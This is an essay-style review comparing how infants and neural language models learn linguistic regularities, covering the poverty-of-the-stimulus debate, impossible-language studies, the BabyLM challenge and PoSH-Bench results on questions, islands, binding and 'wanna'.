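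In the artificial language, learning broad categories improves the transformers' predictions more than learning narrow ones. The vocabulary has 170 words, so before learning anything, a model's surprisal is about log₂ 170 = 7.4 bits. Learning that a Q word comes next reduces this by 2.1 bits, to log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits. Learning the middle and narrow levels reduces it by only one more bit each. The broad categories also help at every point in the core of the sentence, whereas the narrow ones help only with the last word. Training reduces average surprisal, so it may favor broad categories because they are more useful in this language, not because they are broad.

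The experiment also could not have revealed learning that starts with individual items. Its narrowest regularity covers groups of ten words, and every possible sentence occurred only once in the full set, so no phrase was especially common, whereas a child may hear "want some juice?" every day. Wang and colleagues suggest that the narrow-to-broad path is also ruled out for models trained on ordinary text, and say they are certain that these models don't first learn to assemble word fragments and then learn grammar. That conclusion is too strong to draw from networks with one layer and only four numbers per word. In ordinary text, one fragment often makes the next nearly certain, so learning such pairs could reduce surprisal a great deal.

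In a September 2026 follow-up, *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn the contexts of a whole pattern as well as those of single words. They used two patterns, BAA and ABA, where A stands for any of 20 words and B for any of 20 others. Unlike in the infant experiments, the two As in a pattern need not be the same word. Words from a group M appeared in sentences with BAA, and words from a group N in sentences with ABA. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so a model could not separate M from N just by tracking which words occur in the same sentence.

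BERT-style models separated them anyway. In the main model, the vectors for A and B words had formed distinct groups by step 4,000, and those for M and N words by step 39,200. In a control language where M and N both occurred with ABA, a model failed to separate them even after 1.5 million steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that once a model has learned a pattern, it treats the pattern as a unit and learns which contexts it occurs in. The two kinds of learning overlapped, because the second began as soon as the model had started to detect the patterns.

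However, plain transitional probabilities could help the models tell the two groups apart, because a B word can come directly after an M word (when M stands right before BAA) but never directly after an N word. In a more convincing second test, the researchers hid the words on both sides of a B-A pair, and the models used an M or N word elsewhere in the sentence to decide which side should have the other A. One hundred models of each of three sizes learned to do this for combinations they hadn't seen in training. They must have linked the M or N word to an arrangement of other words, though they need not have stored that arrangement as a single unit.

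Infants may learn in similar steps, since 12-month-olds who had heard made-up words run together could then learn how those words combined. In both cases, learning one regularity makes it possible to learn a second, though the second was between words for the infants and between a word and a pattern for the model.

### Differences in mechanism

Infants and language models both learn from statistical regularities in their input, but this does not establish that they learn in the same way. A bigram table, PARSER's stored chunks and Elman's network could each find the words in the 1996 stream, so an infant's success is compatible with all three.

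Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, argue that infants and language models are computationally distinct. Part of their argument is that training models on speech to children, instead of on other text, has no consistent effect on their grammar scores. They reason that it should if models learned as infants do. This is weak evidence, because researchers disagree about how much children depend on such speech. Infants and models differ more clearly in how they learn.

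Most models start with text that software has already divided into tokens. A common method begins with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often. It may split rarer words oddly, as when GPT-3 receives "linguistics" as *ling*, *u* and *istics*. Written English also has spaces between words. The problem of finding word boundaries, which eight-month-olds faced in the syllable stream, is therefore largely solved before training begins.

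The choice of units affects what a model learns. Goriely and Buttery trained a model on 100 million words of phonemes without word boundaries. They formed units by joining sounds that were unlikely to have an utterance boundary between them, instead of joining the most frequent pairs. The model's score on a grammar test designed for child language rose from 74.7 to 85.6 percent, and its score for telling real words from invented ones rose from 71.2 to 84.4 percent. It gained only about one point on BLiMP, another grammar benchmark.

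Models also go through the same text many times. Most of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed made between 3 and 10 passes, so a model trained on 100 million words may process a billion. The organizers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on child-scale data, at first allowed any number of passes, reasoning that people can keep learning from what they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no evidence for this. The challenge now allows at most 10 passes.

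The number of passes through the text affects how to interpret results such as the 180,000 words that were enough for segmentation. A child who hears 50 million words by the age of five, the estimate that Bazin and colleagues use, hears 180,000 words in about a week. But Goriely and Buttery's model had gone through its text of about 700,000 phonemes more than 100 times by the time they saved the first version, after 20,000 steps of 4,096 phonemes each.

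Training is slow partly because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights, changes them only slightly at each step. Elman's network processed nearly 50,000 letters before its error showed word boundaries clearly. The infants in the 1996 study heard only 540 syllables, but they already had eight months of experience with speech, while the network began with random weights.

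A trained model can also learn quickly without any change to its weights, as Llama3 did when it completed ABA sequences after two examples. An infant's two minutes in the laboratory may therefore resemble a prompt more than training. It is uncertain whether infants learn from prediction errors. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that models' surprisal predicts adults' reading times and brain activity, which suggests that adults predict upcoming words. But people could make predictions without learning from the errors, and infants' sensitivity to backward transitional probabilities is equally consistent with a simple association between neighboring syllables.

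Finally, a transformer has exact access to every token in its context, often hundreds or thousands of them, whereas people lose the exact words of a sentence within moments. Some psychologists think that forgetting helps children, because it could direct their attention to nearby words, where many regularities are, and force them to remember patterns instead of exact wording. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this with transformers. To simulate forgetting, they multiplied each attention weight by a number that fell from 1 toward 0 with distance. They trained the models on 10 million words, making about 200 passes over the text.

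Models whose memory began fading with the most recent word predicted text slightly worse than models with perfect memory. When the last three to seven words stayed intact and only earlier ones faded, the models predicted text better and scored higher on BLiMP. This held across ten pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same random weights and used the same data in the same order, so the difference in memory must have caused the improvement.

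With the new memory, the models' surprisal predicted less accurately how long people spend reading each word, both for 181 people who read stories and for ten who read newspaper articles. The predictions should have improved if the memory had made the models more like people. A memory limit can thus help a transformer learn grammar without making it process sentences as people do.

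## The argument that children's input is too poor for syntax

Since the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children can't learn grammar from statistics alone. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses one of his early examples, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Presumably nobody had ever said this sentence, or the same words in reverse order, so Chomsky reasoned that any statistical model would rule out both, although only the first is grammatical. Models that learn vectors for words have overcome this problem and choose the right verb form even in nonsense sentences. Another of his arguments, the poverty of the stimulus, is harder to answer because it concerns what children hear rather than what statistics can do in principle.

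### From limited input to innate grammar

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, lay out the reasoning in five steps:

1. A child has to find the correct grammar among many possible ones.
2. The child hears a finite number of sentences, some of them misleading, and these sentences fit several of the possible grammars.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the correct grammar.
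4. It is not obvious how a general learning procedure could pick that grammar out from the others.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases, specific to language, that guide them to it.

Chomsky calls this innate endowment universal grammar. Children might not need it if parents corrected their syntax, but no parent tells a child that "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.

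The conclusion is that children have biases, which hardly anyone disputes, and that some of these biases are specific to language. The second claim doesn't follow from the difficulty of imagining a general learning procedure that would work, since there may be one that nobody has thought of.

### Two rules for English questions

The standard example is the English yes/no question. A child might learn from pairs such as "The boy can dance" and "Can the boy dance?" to move an auxiliary (a helping verb such as *can* or *is*) to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the child also needs to know which one to move. The child would move the first auxiliary under a linear rule, and the auxiliary of the main clause under a structural rule.

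Both rules turn "The boy can dance with the girl who is singing" into the same correct question, because the main auxiliary comes first. They disagree about "The boy who is singing can dance":

| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Front the first auxiliary | *Is* the boy who singing can dance? |
| Front the main-clause auxiliary | *Can* the boy who is singing dance? |

Only the structural rule produces a grammatical English question. A child could apply the linear rule by going through the words one by one, but to apply the structural rule, the child has to recognize that "the boy who is singing" is a phrase and ignore any auxiliary inside it.

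In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested which rule children use. They had children aged about three to six question a Jabba the Hutt doll, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children, especially the younger ones, made many mistakes, but not the one the linear rule would produce, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" According to Yang and colleagues, children consistently apply the structural rule from the age of about four years and seven months.

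One common mistake was to say *is* three times, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Because both auxiliaries in the prompt are *is*, nobody can tell which one the child copied to the front. The children had also been hearing English for at least three years, so the experiment is better evidence of which rule they ended up with than of how they arrived at it.

### How rare the decisive sentences are

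A child can rule out the linear rule directly only by hearing a question for which the two rules give different results. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the assumption that children almost never hear such questions, noting that they could easily find examples in sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that newspapers don't represent what children hear. They found that fewer than 0.1 percent of sentences in transcripts of speech to children were of this kind. Yang and colleagues found 0.22 percent in their own collection, which includes film subtitles and simple written texts as well as speech.

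Even if decisive sentences are a small percentage of what a child hears, the child may hear many of them. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At an average of five words per sentence, that is 6,000 sentences. If 0.1 percent of them were decisive, the child would hear six a day, or over 2,000 a year. At a tenth of that rate, the child would still hear about 200 a year.

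Legate and Yang anticipated this objection by comparing the rule for forming questions with the rule that English sentences need a subject, which children also learn at around three. Evidence for the subject rule makes up about 1.2 percent of what children hear, over ten times the share for the question rule. But the comparison assumes that both rules require similar amounts of evidence. A learner that considered only the two possible question rules, and trusted what it heard, could decide between them after a single example.

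Other parts of grammar make a better case for poverty. English speakers can ask "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" They can include *that* when asking about the object, as in "Who did you say that Sue loves?" Ziv and colleagues cite counts by Colin Phillips from 11,308 utterances to children:

| Question about | Without *that* | With *that* |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 159 | 2 |
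| Subject | 13 | 0 |

Hearing *that* in none of the 13 subject questions gives a child little evidence that such questions can't include it. *That* occurs in only about one in 80 of the object questions, and at the same rate, 13 subject questions would include it an average of 13/80 times, or 0.16. The child would need about 19 times as much speech to expect three cases, and hearing none would then be fairly good evidence. Children do eventually hear that much speech, so in principle they could learn from the absence. But they would have to keep separate counts for subject and object questions, and it is not clear why a general learner would count these rather than countless other things.

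### Evidence from related sentences

Indirect evidence from related constructions might be enough for a learner to favor the structural rule, even without the decisive sentences.

In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed that models that counted short word sequences in speech to children usually rated correctly formed questions as more likely than incorrect ones. Eight-month-olds can track this kind of statistic in syllables, but here it can work without any information about auxiliaries. A model can reject "Is the boy who singing can dance?" just because the pair *who singing* is rare in English. Kam and others later found that the success did not extend to other types of question.

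Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier asked instead whether a general preference for simple grammars would favor those that build sentences from phrases. Suppose that noun phrases take ten forms, such as "the dog" and "the dog on the mat", and that every sentence is a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. A flat grammar, which only lists sequences of words, needs 10 × 10 = 100 sentence patterns. A hierarchical grammar, which builds sentences from phrases, needs one sentence pattern and ten noun-phrase patterns, 11 in total. Their Bayesian model weighed each grammar's simplicity against how well it predicted real speech to a child, and a hierarchical grammar scored best. A learner that treats "the boy who is singing" as a unit has a reason to skip the auxiliary inside it when forming a question.

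The researchers supplied the candidate grammars, including hierarchical ones, so their result suggests that children don't need an innate preference for hierarchy but leaves open whether they need an innate ability to represent it. The result also describes an ideal learner and doesn't show how a child would search through the possible grammars.

A network's training task can affect which rule it learns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald's reply to critics, describes two studies that used the same training sentences. McCoy and others trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a linear rule. Ahuja and others trained networks to predict text, and these learned the structural rule. A network has to track how the whole sentence fits together to predict every word, but it can use a shortcut if it only converts statements.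 Yang and colleagues point out that most positive results of this kind come from artificial sentences, which are much more orderly than what children hear.

### What large models add

*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) points out that testing whether learners need innate linguistic biases requires a learner without them. Language models come closer to this than anything before them, because nobody builds nouns, phrases or rules of movement into a transformer.

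In 2015, Martin Everaert and others claimed that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in formal structures. Large language models now do very well on such contrasts. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on nine types of minimal pair that feature in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, including three types of yes/no question. It chose the grammatical sentence more than 90 percent of the time on every type.

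Steven Piantadosi drew the most radical conclusion in 2023, when he argued that language models are themselves theories of human language, and better ones than Chomsky's tradition has produced. In 1997, as Millière recounts, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais had already used a much simpler statistical model to argue that children could acquire their vocabulary through general learning.

Futrell and Mahowald take a more moderate position. They think linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know, and that language models don't replace it. They regard the models as "model systems", much as biologists use mice, and as proof that a learner can acquire syntax without built-in grammar. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) compares them to neural networks that helped explain how the eye detects edges without capturing everything about vision.

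Futrell and Mahowald also accept that learners need biases, and that some may even be innate and specific to language. They claim that these biases can be soft preferences instead of strict limits on which grammars a child can consider. One example is a preference for information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. A learner with this preference would do well with human languages, but also with many other kinds of data.

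A model's success also doesn't rule out the kind of structure that Chomsky's followers propose. In *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy argues that a network can embody a theory of formal structure, either because it learns that structure from text or because researchers train it in beforehand. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible, but think the models' success so far should raise confidence in theories based on language use, because the models came from that tradition.

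### Too much text and the wrong kind of knowledge

The most obvious reply is that large models are trained on far more language than any child hears. Ziv and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 was trained on 730 years' worth of language and LLaMA-3.2-3b on over 800,000 years' worth, at 30,000 words a day and counting each token as a word. Success with this much text doesn't count against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is about the few years of language a child hears.

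Another reply is that models acquire a different kind of knowledge. Bolhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call them "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models that analyze strings of words, whereas human language is a different sort of computational system. Futrell and Mahowald answer that training on strings doesn't prevent a system from learning the structure behind them. Children also receive a stream of sound, not diagrams of sentences.

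Roni Katzir, a co-author of the paper on proxies, objects more specifically that speakers distinguish what is correct from what is likely, while a language model provides only probabilities. Speakers can work out that "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, although it is hard to follow and nobody would say it. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong, although people do say such things. GPT-2, for instance, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the first about 64 times as probable.

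Futrell and Mahowald, who give this example, attribute the result to the rarer words in the grammatical sentence. Human judgments also mix grammar with word frequency, plausibility and limits on memory, so linguists compare closely matched sentences. Minimal pairs apply the same method to models. This is a good defense of the tests, but it doesn't show that a model distinguishes correctness from probability. Nobody has yet found such a distinction inside a model, though Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that future research might find one.

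### Models as stand-ins for a theory

Someone who accepts Katzir's objections could still use models as evidence, by treating a model as what Ziv and colleagues call a proxy. The model stands in for a theory of the human mind that also lacks strong linguistic biases, without being such a theory itself. If the model can learn a rule from realistic input, perhaps a human learner of the kind that theory describes could too.

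Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on the rule about *that* and on two other rules, which involve questions with two gaps. In "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?", *which boy* is the object of both verbs, so "loved Ann yesterday" would be wrong. Seven of the models, including GPT-2, preferred the ungrammatical version in most sentence pairs for all three rules. Only LLaMA did better. Newer versions of ChatGPT appear to handle the rule about *that*, though Ziv and colleagues note that the models' training data may have included linguistics papers that explain it.

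A model passed the test if it had even the slightest preference for the correct version. But the test compared the probabilities of different words, such as *yesterday* and *Ann*, in the same position. A model that generally gives names a high probability after *loved* could fail even if it had learned something about gaps, so the failures are less damning than they look. Comparing how each word's probability changes with the rest of the sentence would have measured knowledge of grammar more directly.

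Ziv and colleagues conclude that models currently lend no support to a theory of learning without strong linguistic biases, at least for these rules. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results are not evidence that such a theory is false. Nobody has specified the theory, so we don't know whether the learner it describes would fail where GPT-2 fails. Its supporters would have to say how their learner differs from a transformer before a test of transformers could count for or against the theory.

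### Languages that no human speaks

Chomsky replies that language models learn too much. In 2023, he and two co-authors wrote that the models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*). An impossible language has a kind of rule that no human language has, such as placing a marker exactly four words after the verb.

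Human languages resemble each other in many ways. For example, their rules depend on phrases rather than word counts. An innate bias could explain both this resemblance and how quickly children learn, whereas a learner that acquired any language equally well would explain neither. Futrell and Mahowald compare this objection to a familiar complaint about Ptolemy's astronomy. His system of circles upon circles could fit any path, so its fit to the real ones revealed little about why planets move as they do.

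Chomsky and his co-authors based this claim on a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks easily learned verb agreement even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim more broadly in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2 from scratch on English and on shuffled, reversed and counting-rule versions of it, then compared how quickly perplexity fell. English was the easiest to learn and random shuffles were the hardest, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length. Reversed languages came much closer to English, and languages with counting rules differed only minimally from their controls.

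Bowers and Mitchell object that the large gaps are uninformative, because a random shuffle has no word order to learn and a different order for each sentence length amounts to many languages in one. Arithmetic supports their point about random shuffles. Five different words can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so shuffling a five-word sentence can add up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of surprisal that no learner could remove.

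Reversing the word order of a sentence does not change its probability. Suppose that *dogs* begins a two-word sentence with probability 0.01 and *bark* follows it with probability 0.2. The probability of the sentence is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and it stays 0.002 if one predicts *bark* first and then *dogs*. A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well in both directions, so any gap must come from the learner's biases. GPT-2 did only slightly better on English than on the reversed versions.

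Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that every altered version was harder to learn than English, and that this shows a bias in the right direction. But the preference has not held up well in other languages. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages, each with six kinds of alteration. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two.

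Counting wins in this way treats a tiny difference the same as a large one, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently from the 2024 study and omitted a gradual start to training. They acknowledge that such choices could have affected the results. If so, neither study is much evidence for or against a stable preference for human languages.

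In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on altered English than on matching unaltered English:

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
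| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversal from a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Except for random shuffles, the gaps are smaller in the larger models. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form, which they see as support for Chomsky's view. But the large models had already learned English from an enormous amount of text before they were trained on the altered versions. The models' success may show how well a system that has already learned English can learn a coded version of it, which people can also do to some extent.

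Humans are not a clear standard of comparison either. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and others, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Their brains seemed to process the two differently, so they may have learned the impossible rules through general problem-solving instead of language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) points out that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. A pattern may be missing from the world's languages because of history or because it makes communication harder, even if children could learn it.

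The experiments also do not test the contrast at the center of the question-formation debate. Tim Hunter noted in 2025 that the 2024 study did not compare counting rules with rules based on phrases. Its control language put the marker right next to the verb, a position that a learner can find without knowing anything about phrases. A closer test would compare a language that fronts the first auxiliary with one that fronts the main-clause auxiliary.

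In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest a different use for such experiments. Researchers would change a model's design until it was better at distinguishing possible from impossible languages, then ask whether humans share the feature that made the difference. Kallini and Potts propose starting with memory, since transformers recall long stretches of text perfectly. Thamma and Heilbron's models with fading memory learned English grammar better, but nobody has shown that impossible languages are harder for such models to learn.

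### Where infant statistical learning fits in

Infant experiments bear most directly on the claim that no general learning procedure could find the right grammar. Infants have a general procedure for finding units, and by 12 months they benefit from the predictive dependencies within phrases. If children can discover phrases this way, they already have much of what the structural rule for questions requires, so less of it needs to be innate.

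Supporters of innate grammar can accept all of this. Charles Yang, who counted the decisive questions with Legate, argued in 2004 that infants use statistics but need linguistic constraints to use them successfully. To explain how infants segment runs of one-syllable words, he proposed that they innately assume each word has only one main stress. The two sides differ mainly over where such biases come from. Experiments with eight-month-olds can't settle that, because infants may already have learned some of their biases by that age.

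None of the infant experiments described here trained infants on sentences that fit both a linear rule and a structural one, then tested which rule they had learned. Recognizing which syllables go together requires much less than knowing which auxiliary to move to form a question. Children may get further than tamarins because they have a bias specific to language, but the reason could also be better memory, richer use of the same statistics, or several years of listening to people talk.

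## What models learn from a child's amount of language

Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from about 6 million to about 60 million, or roughly 3,300 to 33,000 words a day. The amount varies widely between communities. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a people of foragers and farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that American children hear fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. The large language model Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. If each token counts as a word, that is 250,000 times the highest estimate for a five-year-old.

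A training set of 15 trillion tokens may contain thousands of examples of a construction that a child almost never hears. Wilcox and colleagues therefore argue that a model's success counts against the poverty of the stimulus argument only if the model was trained on no more examples of the construction than a child normally hears. Because those examples are hard to count in so much text, researchers have started training small models on amounts of language closer to a child's.

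### The BabyLM challenge

In the BabyLM challenge, held since 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on a fixed number of words. The limit is 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track. Ten million is within the range of estimates for how many words a child has heard by age five, and 100 million is above it.

The organizers provide a training corpus, though participants may assemble their own. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list what the 100-million-word version contains:

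| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| Transcribed conversations with children (the CHILDES collection) | 29 million |
| Children's stories | 26 million |
| Film and television subtitles | 20 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 million |
| Conversations between adults | 9 million |

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Bazin and colleagues compared the scores of the leading models:

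| Model or judges | Training words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 0.75 |
| ELC-BERT, a winner in 2023 | 10 million | 0.80 |
| GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024 | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| Individual people | | about 0.9 |
| The same people's judgments combined | | 0.96 |

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next token, like GPT-2, and to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, like BERT. Its designers, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, made the model predict each hidden token one position early, where a next-token prediction would appear, so the same network can do both tasks. Models that fill in hidden tokens generally score higher than models that only predict the next one, but they are less like listeners, who hear a sentence in order and have to produce sentences of their own.

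Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised GPT-BERT's score by only five points, so much of what BLiMP measures seems to be learnable from the smaller amount. How close GPT-BERT's 0.86 is to human performance depends on whether people are scored individually or by their combined judgments. The human data come from 20 paid adults who each judged 335 pairs. Wilcox and colleagues, who organized the first round, describe its best models as a few percentage points short of people on such tests. But individual errors are partly lapses of attention, which mostly disappear when judgments are combined, and GPT-BERT is ten points below the combined score.

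Later rounds have not clearly improved on these results. In 2025 the organizers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline, and no entry in the Strict track beat its best version on the average of the language tasks (63.0, against 58.4 for the track winner). In the Strict-Small track, the winner scored slightly higher than the baselines (58.3 against 57.3). Charpentier and colleagues also tested models at intervals during training. BLiMP scores rose steadily, but when models had to choose past tenses for made-up verbs such as *veed*, their agreement with people began to improve only after the first 10 to 50 million words. Children apply the regular past tense to new verbs well before they have heard 50 million words.

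*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the fourth round, which added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reported that the best English BLiMP score on a May 2026 leaderboard was 80.75 percent, listed under the Strict track. By October, *Qwenfant* (2026) had described a model that led the multilingual track at submission, 11 points above the baseline.

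### Passes and texts that no child gets

Limiting the amount of text a model trains on doesn't limit how many times it processes that text. In 2024, when the challenge didn't yet limit passes through the text, models that made more passes did better. Charpentier and colleagues later introduced a cap of ten passes, because dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and because they wanted to keep teams with more computing power from having too large an advantage. The cap allows 100 million words of exposure for Strict-Small and a billion for Strict. A billion words is still 20 times the 50 million that Bazin and colleagues estimate a child hears by age five. GPT-BERT's scores of 0.81 and 0.86 come from the year before the cap.

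The training texts raise a more serious doubt. Only a third of GPT-BERT's training data in 2024 came from the BabyLM corpus, with another third from educational web pages and the rest from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages generated by a large language model. Bazin and colleagues calculate that about 10 percent of the mixture was speech to children. The model used to generate Cosmopedia had learned from vastly more text than any child hears, and GPT-BERT could gain some of that advantage by training on its clean, orderly sentences. *Qwenfant* has the same problem to a greater degree. Its developers used a pretrained large model to condense the English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, so the text stayed within the word limit but its wording came from another model.

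Nobody has settled what a realistic corpus would contain. The winner of the Strict-Small track in 2025 used no speech to children. The Italian part of BabyBabelLM, the multilingual collection behind the newest track, includes final examinations from secondary schools. Even CHILDES contains much that the children said themselves, although researchers often treat all of it as speech to children. Parents read to their children, so some written language is realistic, and storybooks have richer vocabulary and syntax than conversation. But researchers don't agree on how much of it to include.

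The order of the training text could also matter, since children hear simpler sentences first. Many BabyLM participants have sorted their text from easy to hard, for example by sentence length or vocabulary, but this has not reliably helped. The best results have come from changing the network's design or its training task, so researchers can learn more from the challenge about improving networks than about helping children learn.

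### Networks trained on speech to children

High BLiMP scores are weak evidence of how well models learn the constructions at the center of the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, because BLiMP mostly covers grammar that any large sample of English illustrates. Two earlier studies trained networks only on CHILDES and tested them directly on the disputed constructions.

In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on 9.6 million words of these transcripts. They then tested whether the networks formed yes/no questions by moving the first auxiliary to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary. The networks predicted the transcripts well but did not reliably move the main clause's auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues' networks did learn this rule, but they were trained on artificial sentences.

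A year later, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested the same networks on two types of questions with two gaps. In the first type, like "Which letter did you burn without reading?", *which letter* is the object of both verbs. The second type joins the two verbs with *and*. The networks scored barely above chance on both.

A broader test in the first BabyLM round had a similar result. Models learned to sort sentences into two groups from examples on which a surface rule, such as whether *the* comes before *a*, and a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*, gave the same answer. They were then tested on sentences on which the two rules disagreed. Most models followed the surface rule, including the winner of the Strict-Small track. The winner of the Strict track favored the grammatical rule, but only weakly.

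The networks did poorly in these studies, but each study used a different test, so it was hard to tell whether some constructions were easier to learn than others.

### Four disputed phenomena in one test

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues built PoSH-Bench in 2026 to make that comparison. It covers four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar. The examples here follow its sentence templates:

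| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Can the boy who will help the girl see the dog? | Will the boy who help the girl can see the dog? |
| Islands | Who should the boy call after visiting Mary? | Who should the boy call Mary after visiting? |
| Binding | The girl thinks that the boy likes himself. | The girl thinks that the boy likes herself. |
| *Wanna* | When does Tom wanna sleep? | Who does Tom wanna sleep? |

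An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of, such as a phrase beginning with *after*. Binding concerns which noun a word like *himself* can refer to. *Want to* can't contract to *wanna* when the question is about the subject of the next verb. A speaker can use "Who does Tom want to sleep?" to ask which person Tom would like to fall asleep, but can't use *wanna* in that question.

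Nine tests, each with 500 sentence pairs, cover the four phenomena. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, LSTM recurrent networks, and 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. They trained the neural networks from scratch three times for each amount of text, with different random starting weights. The text was either mostly transcribed speech and simple writing or the same number of words from Wikipedia.

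To test whether indirect evidence is enough, the researchers filtered the child-oriented text. For question formation, they removed every question whose subject contains a relative clause, like "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" For binding, they removed sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word ending in *-self* or *-selves*. They deliberately made the filters too broad. They then read 1,000 of the remaining candidates for each phenomenon and found no decisive questions and six sentences that were decisive for binding. Islands and *wanna* needed no filter, since no ordinary sentence shows directly that a form is forbidden.

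The paper has two versions with somewhat different results. The scores below are from the revised version and are averaged over the tests in each category. The filtered text contained at most 50 million words, so the models in the last three columns were trained on unfiltered text. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million, filtered | Transformer, 50 million, filtered | Transformer, 100 million | LSTM, 100 million | 5-gram, 100 million |
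|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 83% | 64% |
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 52% | 45% | 57% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 76% | 43% |
| *Wanna* | 78% | 85% | 92% | 82% | 74% |

Transformers improved with more text on everything except question formation, where they ended up close to chance. The first version of the paper shows the same pattern at 100 million words, with scores of 80 percent on islands and 51 percent on question formation.

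Missing evidence can't explain the transformers' failure on questions, which has more to do with how they learn. The filter for decisive questions, those for which only the structural rule gives the right answer, removed 0.22 percent of sentences. The 100-million-word corpus has 11.6 million sentences, so the unfiltered text contained up to about 25,000 such questions, and the transformers still did not learn the rule. At 50 million words, they scored 54 percent with or without these questions. Legate and Charles Yang had argued that decisive questions are too rare for children to learn from, but the transformers had plenty of them in the unfiltered text.

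Training on Wikipedia gave better results for questions (60 percent at 100 million words) and much worse ones for *wanna* (66 percent). Wikipedia's sentences average 23.5 words, compared with 8.6 in the child-oriented corpus, so the model sees more complex sentences. But Wikipedia has very little informal speech, the only kind of English in which *wanna* is common.

### What four words of context can do

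The 5-gram models are a useful check on these results because they use only four words of context and can't represent phrases inside phrases. If a 5-gram model passes a test, a transformer could have passed it without learning anything about structure.

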